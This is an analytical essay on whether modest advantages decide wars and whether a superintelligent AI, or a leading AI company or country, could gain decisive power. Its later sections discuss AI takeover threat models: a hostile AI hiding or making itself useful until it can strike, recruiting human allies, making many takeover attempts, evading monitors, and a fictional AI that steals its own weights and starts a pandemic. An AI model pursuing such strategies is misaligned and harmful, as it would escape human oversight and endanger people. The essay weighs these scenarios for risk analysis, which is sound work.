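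Dispersion explains much of this. Drones watch the front day and night, and a tank column gathering to attack draws fire long before it arrives. Both armies therefore hold the line with small, hidden groups, and neither can concentrate its full numbers in one place the way Lanchester's square law requires.

In September 2022 Ukraine attacked a thinly held part of the front near Kharkiv and advanced an average of 7,400 metres a day for eight days. According to Defence Matters, this was the fastest of the operations CSIS compared, which go back to 1914. The following summer, the same army attacked layered fortifications and minefields around Robotyne and advanced 90 metres a day. The advance near Kharkiv was about eighty times faster, mainly because the Russians were less prepared there. This fits Biddle's argument that attackers gain ground quickly when defenders leave them an opening. But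 Kharkiv didn't end the war, because Russia called up some 300,000 more men and dug in.

Ukraine's survival is weaker evidence for error tolerance than it looks, because the United States and Europe have given it weapons, money and intelligence worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A country of the same size without that help might have lost.

### A margin beneath defeat

Nuclear weapons can let a state avoid conquest even after its army has lost. Suppose a country has 200 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and a much stronger enemy destroys 95% of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 10 could still destroy 10 cities. Most governments would not accept that loss for any territory, so an attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying every warhead, and a military advantage that doesn't provide that certainty is of little use. As with the draw margin in chess, the weaker side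 can be far behind in tanks, aircraft and money and still avoid the worst outcome.

France built its nuclear force on this idea. Its strategists called it deterrence of the strong by the weak, and reasoned that France only had to be able to do more damage to the Soviet Union than conquering France was worth. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969, so that an attack on British territory could not destroy its ability to retaliate. The superpowers had thousands more warheads than either country but still could not attack them safely.

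However, the margin that nuclear weapons give a state protects its existence and doesn't help much with anything less. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in defeat despite having tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border and occupied part of Russia's Kursk region for months, and Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon. A threat to start a nuclear war over a few hundred square kilometres is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy the state that made it.

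Deterrence also depends on nobody launching nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. A country protected by nuclear weapons can lose a whole army and recover, but it might not recover from one mistaken launch. The protection would also disappear if an enemy found a way to locate and destroy all the country's warheads at once, which people fear advanced AI could make possible.

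### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the standard examples of a small advantage deciding a war. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was in ruins. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532 with 168 men, and within a year he held the Inca capital. In a 2020 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo cited these conquests and the Portuguese ones in the Indian Ocean as precedents for a small group with a modest technological edge taking over a large part of the world.

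Steel swords, armour and horses let small groups of Spaniards defeat far larger forces in open battle. At Cajamarca they killed thousands of people and lost none of their own, but this was an ambush. Atahualpa had come to a meeting with mostly unarmed attendants, and his army was camped outside the town. By seizing him, the Spanish paralysed a state in which every important order came from the ruler.

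The Spanish could not hold their gains alone. In June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove Cortés out, and he lost several hundred Spaniards, by some counts more than he had landed with. He survived because the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. When he returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native allies, who did most of the fighting and carried the supplies. To these allies, the war was a rebellion against the Aztecs, and the Spanish were useful newcomers.

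Smallpox had arrived in 1520 with another Spanish expedition. Between the two campaigns it killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, so it did not weaken only his enemies. But the Spaniards were mostly immune, and as native leaders died, Cortés could influence who replaced them.

Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar. The war had followed the death of the previous ruler, probably in an epidemic. Peoples the Incas had recently conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, joined the Spanish. When the Incas united in 1536, they besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cusco for about ten months, and destroyed several relief columns by rolling boulders onto them in mountain passes. The Spanish in Cusco held out with native help, but an Inca state survived in the mountains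 until 1572.

Disease can't be the whole explanation, as Kokotajlo's third case shows. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, in 1511 with about 1,200 men, even though disease in the tropics killed the Portuguese faster than it killed their enemies. But he took ports that his ships could supply and defend. He did not conquer the inland kingdoms, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

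The famous cases are the successful ones, and other Spanish campaigns failed with much the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro had. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. Hernando de Soto marched some 600 through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539 and lost about half of them without conquering anything. In southern Chile the Mapuche took up horses, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and kept their independence for more than 300 years. The main thing the Spanish lacked in these campaigns was a centralised empire to capture, with subjects who wanted it to fall.

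The conquests show that a small force with an advantage can win battles against enormous odds, and can win a war if it can recruit an army from the enemy's own people. They are poor evidence that the advantage would have won the wars without those recruits.

### Why the loser of a battle can win the war

Losses in a battle compound within hours, before the losing side can replace them, but a war leaves time between battles to recruit. Suppose an occupying army wins every fight against a guerrilla force, killing 100 guerrillas and losing 20 soldiers each time. If the guerrillas recruit another 100 people before the next fight, then after 250 defeats they are as strong as they were at the start, and the occupier has lost 5,000 soldiers. In Vietnam, the Americans won most of the large battles, and 58,000 Americans died compared with about 1.1 million communist soldiers by Hanoi's count, but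 the Americans still left in 1973.

The two sides also need different things. The guerrillas win if they still exist when the occupier leaves, just as a chess player who needs only a draw doesn't have to attack. In the gambler's ruin, the stronger player was nearly certain to win only because neither player could leave or find more money. But the weaker side in a war can often retreat into mountains or across a border, and get support from an ally that opposes the other side.

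The Iraq War included both kinds of fighting. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, and about 140 American soldiers had died by the time President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May. More than 4,000 died in the insurgency that followed.

A small advantage decides a war as reliably as a battle when the losing side has no time to recover and nowhere to retreat. Tenochtitlan stood on an island, and Cortés's boats and allies cut it off. France in 1940 had allies and an overseas empire, but the Germans broke through at Sedan and reached the Channel within ten days of invading, before the French could rebuild their line. The French government sought an armistice within six weeks of the invasion. The defeat lasted only four years, though, because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States kept fighting Germany.

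## Does greater intelligence assure victory outside games?

Weaker sides have survived many wars because they had refuges, allies or time to recover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI, doubt that these advantages would save humanity from an AI that thinks far better than people do. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which is sure to beat a person even though nobody can predict its moves. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls", such as how events will unfold, from "easy calls", such as where they will end. They think the result of a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI is an easy call.

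They also argue that such a conflict is likely, because developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they want. Error tolerance matters mainly for whether an AI would win a conflict, which is a separate question from whether it would want one.

### What the chess comparison assumes

A person who could predict every move the chess program Stockfish makes could play those moves and be just as strong, so weaker players can't predict them all. They can still predict that they will lose, because Stockfish picks each move to help it win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can foresee losing to a superhuman AI without foreseeing how.

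Greater intelligence assures victory outside games only if the real world resembles chess in having a lot of headroom above human ability and in being sharp enough for the better player to win. It would not help at noughts and crosses or at tossing coins. People are sure that Stockfish would beat a human largely because they have seen the results of many games, and nobody has such a record for conflicts between humanity and a superhuman AI.

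The size of the advantage also matters. Under Tullock's formula, a side that wants a 99% chance of winning needs 99 times its rival's resources when the steepness is 1, but only 2.5 times when it is 5. A side with an enormous advantage can therefore win even in a forgiving domain, unless luck limits its chance of winning.

MIRI's researchers expect a superintelligence to have an enormous advantage over humans. *The Problem* describes it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about 200 years of thinking every week. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect humanity to lose to an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human", because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without breaks. That claim relies much more on small advantages deciding outcomes in the real world.

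Fast thinking doesn't speed up everything else. If experiments take up a tenth of a research project's time, thinking 10,000 times faster shortens the project only about tenfold. MIRI accepts that tests would slow an AI down, but expects it to plan as space probe designers do, using simulations and few real trials. It might also work with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments.

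### Intelligence as one advantage among several

Katja Grace gave one of the fullest replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), where "x-risk" means the risk of human extinction or something as bad. She points out that some tasks leave more room for improvement than others. A machine can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than people already do, and a brilliant designer could hardly improve the fork, but arithmetic left a lot of room because people can hold only a few digits in their heads. In a contest, a competitor can always gain from being better than the opponent, but the opponent may improve too. If brilliant AI prosecutors faced brilliant AI defence lawyers, the verdicts might be much the same as they are now.

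Grace also doubts that people rule the planet because of their individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a stone-age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary present-day American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because he inherited the discoveries of millions of people and can trade with millions more. So we should not expect an AI slightly cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society. Building the first atomic bombs took the Manhattan Project about 100,000 people and several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it.

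Among people, a modest edge in intelligence seems to help only modestly. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have few of them.

These comparisons are good evidence against the claim that any edge in intelligence is enough to win. They are weaker evidence about a very large edge, since the people compared all have similar brains and live under the same laws. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare people with orangutans. Few people want to harm orangutans, but people destroy their forests to use the land for other things, and the orangutans can't stop them.

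If culture gave humans that power, much depends on whether AI systems could take part in it. Grace thinks they would probably absorb written knowledge and coordinate better than people do, though they might miss what people learn only by living and working together. She therefore treats the total amount of AI thinking as the main unknown. AI systems that together slightly outdid von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but does not think it can be called overwhelmingly likely.

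### People with AI tools of their own

A chess player may not consult a program during a tournament game, but people in a conflict with an AI could use every other AI they had. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant comparison is therefore between an AI and people assisted by AI. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program that passes certain tests, from AI that plans over years. They imagine a company run by a person with AI engineers and advisers competing with one run entirely by AI. If long-term planning depends less on intelligence than engineering does, the AI-run company would have little advantage.

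Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, and members of parliament about 0.7. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers, who are about three standard deviations above average.

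However, companies might have other reasons not to do that, such as wanting leaders whom employees trust or who know the business. The scores show that these jobs don't require very high intelligence, but they can't show how well someone with far more than human intelligence would do them.

Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone in "advanced chess" tournaments. They know of no major tournament of this kind since programs became much stronger with AlphaZero in 2017, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If the same happened in business or war, a side that kept people in charge would decide more slowly and no better. Barak and Edelman reply that people could still judge proposals they couldn't have thought of, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. But that works better for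 a bridge design than for a ten-year strategy, which nobody can check until it has been carried out.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some things are hard to predict however intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Heninger and Johnson say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that a domain can lack headroom because it is too easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nobody can become good at it.

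Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces between three round bumpers of radius R, which stand at least a distance L apart. Suppose the path of the ball towards a bumper is uncertain by a small distance d. Because the bumper is round, the two edges of that range hit it at slightly different angles and bounce off in different directions. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, the uncertainty has grown to at least

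(2L / R) · d

With L at 5 cm and R at 2 cm, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so the ball might hit the next one squarely or miss it altogether. Quantum physics prevents anyone from preparing the ball much more precisely than to an atom's width, so nobody can predict more than 12 bounces.

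By the same formula, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces, and a million times more precision would add only about nine. In a chaotic system, even an enormous advantage in measurement and calculation extends predictions by only a few steps.

Good pinball players still beat bad ones easily. Heninger explains that good players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that score points and return it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the argument, suggests that an AI could do something similar by steering events instead of predicting them, as rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright. The reply also argues that chaos doesn't stop people from making plans that work, so it can't rule out better ones. It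 concludes that people who rely on the chaos argument would have to show that humanity has already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Commenters on *superintelligence is not omniscience* add that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

The limit of prediction is also not always clear. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about 10 days, and many meteorologists have thought the limit was about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test with GraphCast, an AI weather model. The researchers searched for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts of the weather that followed, and found some that kept forecasts useful for up to 27.5 days.

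This was a test in hindsight, so nobody can yet make such forecasts. The same starting conditions helped a second weather model, Pangu-Weather, much less, which suggests that some of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. GraphCast may also be too coarse to include the small disturbances that grow fastest. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which uses a version of GraphCast with grid cells about 110 kilometres wide, limits its findings to large-scale weather for this reason. The two-week limit may be too low, but the test doesn't show that there is no limit.

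If parts of the human brain are chaotic, as Heninger and Johnson think likely, even a superintelligence could not always foresee how a person would react. That would make precise, lasting control of individuals difficult. This unpredictability would hinder fraud less, because fraud can succeed even if only a few of the people approached believe it.

### Starting from behind

Stockfish starts a normal game with as many pieces as its opponent, but an AI would start a conflict with no army, land or legal rights. It would be more like a chess program playing without its queen, which an amateur can beat. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes this objection to the fictional story of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus observes that people could have made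 each step harder. AI companies could guard their models more closely, laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful model writes. There may also be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on humanity's side.

The best reply to the objection about resources is that an AI could choose when the contest starts. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself useful or stay hidden until it could win with one blow. A Go program can't delay the game until it has more stones, and a chess player who starts with fewer pieces can make up the deficit only if the opponent errs. But an AI could wait while companies and governments willingly gave it money, computers and control of machines. It might also recruit allies from among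 the people it opposed, as the Spanish did in their conquests.

Waiting is risky for an AI. Its developers might replace it with a newer model, or examine it and discover its plans. A rival AI with different goals might act first. An AI that feared any of these would have a reason to act early, while its chances were still poor.

MIRI also argues that the world gives a superior mind far more options than a chessboard does, so defenders could prepare for a hundred kinds of attack and still miss the one that came. This is plausible, but more options don't always make a small advantage in skill more decisive. In the Hex experiments, a larger board left more to learn but didn't increase the effect of an advantage in training. The world also gives defenders more ways to hide, recover and find help than a chessboard does.

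People make many mistakes, and an AI could exploit them without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position that a beginner can see is drawn, because White's extra pieces can't break through, but that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White. The program still beats everyone because such positions are rare. A weakness that opponents can trigger on purpose is much more serious, as KataGo's defeats by amateurs showed. Whether an AI's blind spots would save people depends on whether people could find them in time and steer the conflict towards them.

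### One try or many?

MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts and would need only one to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 63%. Repetition here favours the side that can survive its failures and wins permanently with one success. In a gambler's ruin, by contrast, each loss uses up the weaker side's reserves and a single win does not end the contest.

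However, a failed takeover would warn people, who might shut down the AI or at least close the gap it had used. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next. The AI would then have only about a 19% chance of ever succeeding, however many times it tried, compared with 65% after ten attempts if people learned nothing and the chance stayed at 10%. It could avoid this by making all its attempts at once, as MIRI suggests, but the attempts might share a flaw, or one might expose the others.

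Each attempt would probably also involve a long chain of steps. An AI that had to pass 20 steps undetected, with a 95% chance at each, would succeed 36% of the time. If detection means deletion, the AI has only one try, and a longer chain favours the defenders. If it can repair a failed step or retreat and start again, the advantage returns to the AI.

Engineers usually make new machines reliable by letting early versions fail and fixing them. MIRI argues that this won't work for an AI strong enough to take over, because its first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, even in a society that can absorb many small accidents. MIRI calls this single chance the "first critical try". Tests on weaker systems may not reveal how a stronger one would act when it could seize power.

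Kraus questions whether there would be such a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to win. If abilities grow gradually, an AI might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success, fail, and give people a warning they survive. A sudden jump in abilities might leave them without that warning. The pace of progress therefore matters as much as how readily a small advantage in skill decides real-world outcomes, because it determines which side gets more than one try.

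### Do level forecasts mean that forecasters have reached a ceiling?

Plans depend on predictions, so people's record at forecasting world events should show whether there is much room to improve on human judgement. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews the evidence on human experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this as a sign that the task was impossible. But in Tetlock's later contests, on questions with nearer deadlines, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They predicted events 300 days ahead as well as other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

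AI systems recently caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of professionals with teams of AI programs on the same questions. In 2026 the two did about equally well, although the professionals had been far ahead the year before.

A tie could mean that both teams are close to the best forecasts anyone could make. The way that forecasting contests keep score makes this more likely than it sounds. One common measure is the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and lower is better. If an event has a real chance p and a forecaster gives it a chance f, the average score is

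2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. For events that happen 80% of the time, someone who always says 50% scores 0.50, someone who says 70% scores 0.34, and a perfect forecaster, who says 80%, scores 0.32. Moving from 50% to 70% improves the score by 0.16, while moving from 70% to 80% improves it by only 0.02. Metaculus uses a different formula, but other standard scores also flatten near the best forecast. Two good forecasters can therefore have nearly the same score even if one understands events noticeably better.

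A tie could also occur as a fast-improving competitor overtakes its rival. AI systems closed a wide gap in about a year and could still pull ahead. The two teams may also be level because they rely on much the same published information. In that case the information limits both teams, and an AI that collected its own could still pass that limit.

A better test would average the two teams' forecasts. If the average were much more accurate than either team's own forecasts, each team would know something the other didn't, and neither could be at the ceiling. Even a clear ceiling would be limited evidence about a takeover, because contest forecasters predict events they have no part in, while an AI that wanted power would be trying to make events happen.

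### Computer security

A single flaw in a program can let an attacker into an otherwise perfectly defended computer, whereas a forecaster who gets one question wrong can still get the next one right. AI makes it easy to search for flaws, so it might favour attackers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He concluded that AI would strengthen some of them and weaken others, so there is no single answer to whether it favours attackers or defenders.

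In their 2021 article *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used contest functions to model ground invasions and attacks on software. They found that as both sides invest more, the advantage goes first to the attacker and later to the defender.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws that would let an attacker in. Attackers and defenders search equally hard and independently, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers then need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

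| Share of the flaws each side finds | Chance that the attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When both sides find few flaws, attackers usually fail. As both search harder, attackers gain quickly, since they need to find only one flaw while defenders need to find all of them. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, attackers have hardly any left to use. The two sides are equally skilled throughout this example, but the result swings from one extreme almost to the other. Improvements in AI could therefore make computers much less safe at first and much safer later.

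Defenders may take a long time to reach the safe end of the table. If each hour of searching finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, finding 99% of the flaws takes 44 times as much searching as finding 10%. Programmers also keep adding code with new flaws, and many small organisations are slow to install fixes. Barak and Edelman suggest a more thorough remedy, in which AI helps people write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Greater intelligence would not help an attacker break a program with no flaws, just as it does not help a player beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, although the attacker could still try to trick the people who use the program.

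One flaw doesn't always give attackers what they want, either. Lohn argues, among other things, that attackers have to get through every layer of protection, and that defenders can watch their own networks and recover from an attack. He also cites the limited role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine as some evidence that they are less useful in war than many people expected.

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became much better at finding unknown flaws in widely used software and at carrying out long stretches of an attack with little human help. Companies used the same abilities to find and repair flaws in their own programs. This roughly matches the rising part of the table, but it could also be the start of a lasting advantage for attackers.

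### Choosing the ground

Kahneman and Klein counted warfare among the domains that are uncertain but still reward skill, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. In computer security, small mistakes can go from tolerable to decisive and back as both sides improve. Long-range politics may leave little room for anyone to improve, while research that depends mainly on thinking probably leaves a great deal. Greater intelligence would therefore make victory likely in some domains and add little in others.

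That variety helps an AI that can choose where to compete, because it needs only one sharp domain in which a win would give it control of the rest. Hacking a bank, for instance, might earn it money but wouldn't by itself defeat an army. People can make some domains more forgiving in advance by repairing software quickly, keeping backups offline and checking orders for dangerous genetic material.

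## Would a modest lead in AI give one company or country lasting power?

A superhuman AI that obeyed its owners could win conflicts for them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. Some writers expect the first company or country with such an AI to gain this advantage, even if its rivals are only a few months behind.

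A modest lead in AI would give one company or country lasting power only if the lead in time became a lead in capability, that lead became power over rivals, and the power lasted. Each of these steps could fail.

### From months to multiples

Suppose two companies improve at the same pace and one is six months ahead. Capability here means something countable, such as the amount of useful computation a company can run. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable.

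Tullock's contest formula converts these gaps into chances of winning. If the leader is L months ahead, capability doubles every T months and the steepness is m, the leader wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−m·L/T))

The table applies this formula to a six-month lead. The last two columns show how long a lead the formula requires for a 99% chance of winning.

| Steepness m | Chance of winning, doubling every 4 months | Chance of winning, doubling every month | Lead for 99%, doubling every 4 months | Lead for 99%, doubling every month |
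|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 70% | 133 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 74% | 98% | 27 months | 6.6 months |
| 5 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 5.3 months | 1.3 months |

Multiplying the steepness, m, by five has the same effect as making progress five times as fast. Nobody has measured m for a contest between AI powers. It was about 1.3 for training compute in Hex and 0.8 or less in wars between strong and weak states, and values like these would put a six-month lead near the middle row. A 74% chance of winning is far from decisive, because a leader that started a war at those odds would lose about one time in four. If the contest were as steep as a battle between armies of 1,000 under Lanchester's law, a two-week lead would be decisive.

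### What faster progress does to a lead

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead in AI could bring a large military advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then matter as much as the 20 to 30 years by which he thinks American technology led Iraq's in 1991. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones.

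The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than he suggests. In Biddle's simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, American technology produced a one-sided victory only when the enemy made serious mistakes, and a rival AI power might make fewer.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain such an advantage even if takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, involved no sudden jump. He reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology was enough to dominate others during the Industrial Revolution. If takeoff resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

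He later found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that a project three years ahead at the start would still be three years ahead once progress sped up, but that depends on where the progress comes from. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. AI projects that kept all their discoveries to themselves would behave like this. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries that its rivals can also use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them hardly changes as they speed up, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

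In the formula, only the ratio L/T matters. If public progress runs ten times as fast, L and T are both divided by ten, so a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months and the leader's chance of winning stays the same. Private progress shortens T but not L, which raises the leader's chance. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He still guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when takeoff began could probably gain a decisive advantage.

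### AI that improves AI

A leader could come to depend less on public discoveries if its own AI systems did the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes writers and company leaders who expect this to make any lead permanent. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the best systems will make the fastest progress, so the gap will keep growing. The paper quotes an Anthropic investor presentation in which the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

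The economist Tobias Sytsma modelled the conditions for this at RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows the gaps between a leading and a trailing group of countries in the quality of their AI, its use in the economy, and the hardware that runs it. The most important part is a feedback on the technology gap, which by itself works as

dG/dt = λ·G

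Here G is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' technology. If λ is negative, copying closes the gap, and if λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens. After five years, the 2.8-fold gap from the earlier example would shrink to 1.3-fold at λ = −0.3, but grow to 5.5-fold at λ = 0.1 and to more than 300,000-fold at λ = 0.5.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In just over half of the runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The gap tended to close in about 20% of the runs. A longer head start made the large gaps larger, but the share of runs in which the gap closed stayed between 20% and 24%. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback and hardly at all on the length of the head start.

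The feedback depends on the assumed range of λ, though. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight had positive feedback (λ above zero). Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had positive feedback. About 78% of the runs with positive feedback reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations show what follows if AI research feeds on itself, but not how likely that is.

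The top of the range also looks too high. Sytsma derived it from estimates that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast. That speedup would widen G by a constant amount each year, but in the equation G widens by more each year.

A follower that has fallen behind could still try to slow the leader. Sytsma tested this response starting when the income gap reached fivefold, using measures such as restricting the leader's access to chips and its ability to build more hardware. The most forceful intervention prevented a hundredfold income gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it. The model leaves out alliances and war, both of which might be likely responses to a rival five times as rich.

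### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need better weapons or even a conflict. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a purely economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the larger economy pulls away. In Davidson's simplest version, an economy of size Y grows at the rate

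dY/dt = k·Y²

If A and B are the sizes of two such economies, 1/B − 1/A stays constant. Suppose they start at 55 and 45. When the larger has grown tenfold, to 550, the smaller has reached 171. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, to 5,500, the smaller has reached only 237, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.2 to 23. The formula eventually makes the larger economy infinite, so it can describe only a limited period before resources or physical limits slow growth.

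One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose to a united rest of the world. A single country or bloc needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

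Davidson finds the objection that followers copy the leader fairly convincing. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI systems would therefore instruct German workers in German factories, for example, and many of the resulting robots would be German. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely form is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips. Members of such a coalition might also worry that it would later split, since if 51 members out of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then try to do the same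 to the remaining 25.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect shares of power to stay roughly where they started. He considers a world in which a hostile AI controls 1% of all resources and people control 99%. Suppose that people split into 99 equal groups, each as good as the AI at turning resources into influence. Each group can copy, or "steal", any strategy the AI finds, so the AI and each group should gain about the same influence, and people would keep about 99% of the total.

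This argument implies that the larger side in a race between companies or countries is protected. A leader with a quarter of the world's resources can't expect to dominate everyone else if they can do whatever it does. The argument guarantees nothing to a side with less than half, because a majority can combine against it, as Davidson's blocs do. It also assumes that everyone can carry out the same strategies. A country whose AI can't design a new weapon can't copy a rival that builds one, so a large enough lead in technology removes the protection. The assumption holds better when the lead is small and rivals can copy quickly.

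### Turning capability into power

An AI system 64 times as capable doesn't make an army 64 times as strong, because armies also need soldiers, fuel, factories and time. If those stay the same and strength rises only with AI capability to the power of 0.3, a 64-fold lead makes a country 3.5 times as strong, and a 2.8-fold lead makes it 1.4 times as strong. At a steepness of 1, the chance of winning then falls from 98% to 78% with the 64-fold lead and from 74% to 58% with the 2.8-fold lead.

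In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that people who want their country to race to AGI seem to imagine a level of AI that defeats anyone at the level just below. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.) Dominance may instead require a much larger lead, such as level 30 against level 15, with no single step making the difference. They also cite research on earlier technologies with many uses, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robots have improved more slowly than software, so a leader in AI might have excellent designs but too few factories to build them.

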